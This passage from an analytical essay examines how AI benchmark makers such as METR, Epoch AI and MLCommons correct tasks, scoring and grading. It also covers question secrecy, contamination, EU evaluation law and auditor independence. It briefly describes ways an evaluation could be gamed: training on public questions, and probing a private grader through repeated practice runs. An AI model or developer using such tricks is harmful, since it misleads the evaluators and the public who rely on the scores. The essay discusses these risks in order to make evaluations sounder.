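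| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

GPT-5's estimate rose by more than half even though the model had not changed. If METR had measured only Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks and kept GPT-5's old figure, Opus 4.5's time horizon would have appeared to be 2.3 times GPT-5's. When both models are measured on the new tasks, the ratio is 1.5.

Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old margins of error, and the seventh, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, falls just below. This offers limited reassurance because the old margins were very wide. A week before the revision, one of the method's main authors warned in a note from METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

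METR had changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so it ran three models on all four combinations of old and new tasks and software to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
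| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

On the new tasks, switching software changed the estimates by at most three minutes. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new. The size of the new tasks' effect therefore depends on the software, though the tasks clearly matter more for o3 than the software does. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

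METR also ran two more models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, but neither comparison included GPT-5. An evaluator that can run only a few models under both the old and new setups should include those whose scores changed most.

The revision also made progress look faster, because estimates for older models fell and estimates for recent ones rose. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days under the old version and every 131 days under the new one. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which METR describes as progress being 20% more rapid, but the number of doublings in a year rose by 26%. Annual growth rose from a factor of about 4.6 to about 6.9. Someone who used the old estimates for older models and the new ones for recent models would see even faster growth, partly because the test changed.

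METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. These weaknesses are better grounds for an objection than the revision itself, and outsiders can find them because METR documented the revision well.

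A public log of objections would also have helped. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR's first task set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, and that AI companies could prepare for them because their topics were public. METR's January announcement gives METR's reasons for adding tasks but does not mention the post, so readers can't tell whether METR accepted the objection.

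### METR's correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation that had made recent models look more capable than its data supported. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = logistic function of [slope × (log of time horizon − log of task length)]

The slope describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's calculation penalized steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated time horizon. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, its time horizon is eight hours with a slope of 1 and about 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8.

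The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six to nearly 98 hours, according to AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), whose author works at METR, gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

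The correction was small compared with those intervals, but worth making because the mistake raised the estimates for strong models as a group and made recent progress look faster.

METR was able to recalculate its figures from existing records, without new runs. Its public page gives the date of the correction and offers both the original version and version 1.1. But METR did not give the corrected calculation a new version number, so "version 1.1" can refer to figures from before or after 3 March, and a quoted figure needs a date to show which is meant.

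METR's account also covers choices that were not mistakes. Other reasonable curves would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by up to 35%. Capping every task at eight hours, in case METR had overestimated the longest ones, would lower recent estimates by 10 to 15%. Using the same slope for every model predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's standard method. When several options are defensible, an evaluator could choose one after seeing the results and call it a correction. It seems safer to correct mistakes immediately but save changes of method for the next numbered version, and to publish the alternatives in the meantime, as METR did.

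### Epoch's correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. It published these counts and kept version 1 available.

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. It said its earlier review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and conservatively assumed an error rate of 10%. An unlucky sample probably doesn't explain the low estimate, because if 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of just 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about once in 3,500 tries. The first reviewers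 probably missed most of the errors, so a second opinion on a sample is weak evidence that a difficult test is sound.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that models rank similarly on version 2 and the old version, but all score higher on version 2. The old version was therefore reasonable for comparing models but a poor measure of how much of this mathematics they could do.

It is harder to say how much of a model's gain came from the corrections. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest part, rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the gain to the corrected problems. But the two figures come from different dates, and the corrections can't quite explain the whole gain. Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and tests models on the others. If that left 48 problems in version 1, GPT-5.5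 had solved 17. Epoch then corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if the model had solved none of those 19 before and solved all 12 corrected ones afterwards, its score would be 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections probably contributed less than that, because the model is unlikely to have solved all 12.

Running the same model with the same settings on both versions would answer the question better. Epoch could re-grade its stored answers to problems where only the official answer was wrong, but it would have to run the model again on problems that were themselves wrong.

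### AILuminate's versions and grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, published a trial version of its AILuminate safety benchmark before asking anyone to rely on the results. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* defined 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, and stated that nobody should use this version to assess the safety of AI systems. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 with 12 categories. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons expected to find and fix problems over time. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025.

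MLCommons has a similar policy for its draft jailbreak benchmark. It tests only open-weight models and leaves their names out of the report, so that no company gets bad press because of an unfinished criterion. The disadvantage is that readers can't connect a result to a product.

AILuminate's grades depend on a reference system. A model is "Good" if it gives forbidden answers between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference, "Fair" if it does so between 1.5 and 3 times as often, and "Poor" above that. Suppose a model and the reference both give forbidden answers to 2% of prompts, so the model is "Good". If a later version used a reference with a rate of 1%, the same model would drop to "Fair". If the reference rose to 4%, a model that had also worsened to 4% would still be "Good". A developer could fairly object to the lower grade in the first case, but the public should be more worried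 about the second. Publishing the underlying percentages would make both changes visible. The top grade is safer in this respect because it requires a rate below 0.1% regardless of the reference.

### Which questions the developer may see

A developer has to see an evaluation's questions to check them, but it can then train its model on them. This can happen unintentionally, because public questions end up in the text that companies collect for training.

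Unequal access to a benchmark can cause suspicion, as it did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch withholds. Epoch may test any company's models but can't show the problems to others without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI could therefore check the problems for errors, or train on them, while its rivals could do neither. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch admitted that it should have been clearer with them.

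The 50 withheld solutions offer a partial check. Suppose a model solves 60% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen and 40% of the other 50. If the two sets are equally difficult, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But a gap of 60% to 50% would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. Testing rival companies' models on both sets would show whether one set is harder.

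There are three main ways to let developers check a test without giving all of it away.

| Method | What the developer can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release a sample | The style of the questions and roughly how many are faulty | The developer can't check the secret questions individually |
| Have a trusted third party hold the set | Specific complaints, which the third party investigates | The developer has to trust someone else's reading |
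| Write fresh questions each round and release the old ones | Every question, after the round ends | It costs more, and the rounds may differ in difficulty |

AILuminate mainly uses a released sample. For each language, it has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an open demonstration test as a 10% random sample of the official test. If a developer found 60 faulty prompts among the 1,200 in this sample, it could estimate that about 5% of the official prompts were faulty, with a margin of error from about 4% to 6.5%. The sample must be random, because otherwise an evaluator could release its best questions.

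MLCommons lets developers publish only official test results, so they cannot advertise a practice score. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), no developer gets the official prompts or the grading model in advance. However, the online practice test uses the same private grading model, so a developer could learn which responses pass by running the test many times. A limit on the number of attempts would be sensible.

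METR's tasks show why a good score on public questions is hard to interpret. About 15% of the tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. Without those tasks, the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model succeeded every time on one public task that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of task. That seems plausible, but results on secret tasks of the same type would be better evidence.

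A third party works best when the dispute concerns a few secret questions. Someone both sides trust could read the questions and the model's answers, then report which complaints are correct without releasing the text. If the dispute concerns the whole design of a test, releasing the old questions after each round is more convincing, because anyone can examine them. To compare rounds, the evaluator can keep part of the old set secret and reuse it. If models do as well as before on 50 reused questions but worse on 150 new ones, the new questions are probably harder.

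For a safety test, the evaluator should also consider what an attacker could learn from a published question. Releasing prompts about insults does little damage, but a working method for getting past a model's safeguards may need to stay private until the developer has fixed the weakness.

### What a developer can demand under EU law

A charity or newspaper can usually decide whether to reply to a developer, but the European Commission has legal duties when it evaluates a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many tasks. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the law when the provider's documents aren't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline. Since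 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

- Right to reply. Before the Commission takes a measure against a provider, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. It can act first in urgent cases but then has to hear the provider as soon as possible. Before imposing a fine, it must also send its preliminary findings.
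- Access to the file. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone facing an adverse decision access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets.
- Appeal. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, normally within two months. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

The right to reply applies when a provider faces a measure or a fine, so an evaluation that leads to neither may never produce a formal hearing. It is also unclear how far the right of access to the file covers secret test questions, since the Commission could argue that releasing them would spoil the test. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines to separate implementing rules.

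The procedure is also slow compared with the life of an AI model. A provider that wins in court after two years may no longer sell the model, but it would still benefit because the Commission would have to avoid the same mistake in later evaluations.

### Standards for auditors and evaluators

ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, requires a documented complaints process in which someone who did not take part in the disputed work makes or approves the decision. An AI evaluator could adopt this rule without waiting for a law. Even a small charity could arrange for another evaluator to review its disputes, though two organisations that always review each other may become too lenient.

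METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for audits that rely on a company's private information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people who move between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait before working on related audits. Auditors could also define their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen.

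These rules address a weakness in current practice, where a company can use the contract that grants access to influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor paid by the company it assesses has a reason to accept weak objections even if nobody asks it to. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees public companies' accountants. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be useful against an auditor that repeatedly gave in to companies or ignored correct objections, but a dispute over three misread replies would need a quicker process.

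### Criteria that bend and criteria that never change

An evaluator can end up with a biased criterion even if every objection it accepts is correct. Suppose a model truly answers 700 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, but errors in the answer key mark 60 of its correct answers wrong and 40 of its wrong answers correct. The model scores 68%. The developer reports the 60 errors that lowered the score, and the evaluator fixes them. The model now scores 74%, which is further from the true 70%. As with a one-sided audit, the remedy is to also check the answers that were marked correct.

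Refusing every change is the opposite mistake. Evaluators have a good reason to keep a criterion fixed, since changes make results harder to compare over time. But results from a test with known errors can be comparable and still wrong, and evaluators can't use a saturated test to tell which model is safer.

| | Signs that a criterion bends to suit the firms judged | Signs that it never changes |
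|---|---|---|
| Accepted objections | Nearly all come from those firms and improve their results | The evaluator accepts none, or doesn't reply |
| Difficult items | The evaluator drops the ones that leading firms fail | The evaluator adds none, although most systems pass the rest |
| Safety threshold | It moves after a major firm falls below it | It stays the same after new evidence of harm |
| Old results | They disappear | They stand uncorrected after the evaluator learns of a mistake |

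Whether a correction raises or lowers scores is not enough to show whether an evaluator is independent. FrontierMath's correction raised scores, and OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, so the change may appear to have been made to suit the company. But the rankings barely changed, and a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, came first on the new version. METR's January revision moved estimates in both directions, and its March correction lowered those for recent models. Lower scores don't prove independence either, because low capability estimates can also suit a company.

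Company involvement by itself is also a weak sign of bias. MLCommons lists employees of Meta and NVIDIA among the speakers at AILuminate's launch. Company employees know how the systems work and may notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. The risk of bias is greater if they can vote on the thresholds their employers have to meet, or see proposed changes before everyone else. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing proposed changes for comment and reserving the final vote for people who don't work for the companies tested.

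Planned revisions help against both failures. If an evaluator announces that it will review its criterion every January, companies have less to gain from pressing for a change after a bad result, and critics know when the evaluator has to answer them. The evaluator should correct errors that change a published finding without waiting for the review. Fast progress in AI may require reviews more than once a year. METR reported by the end of February 2026 that its new set of long tasks was nearly saturated, a month after it had doubled the number of them.
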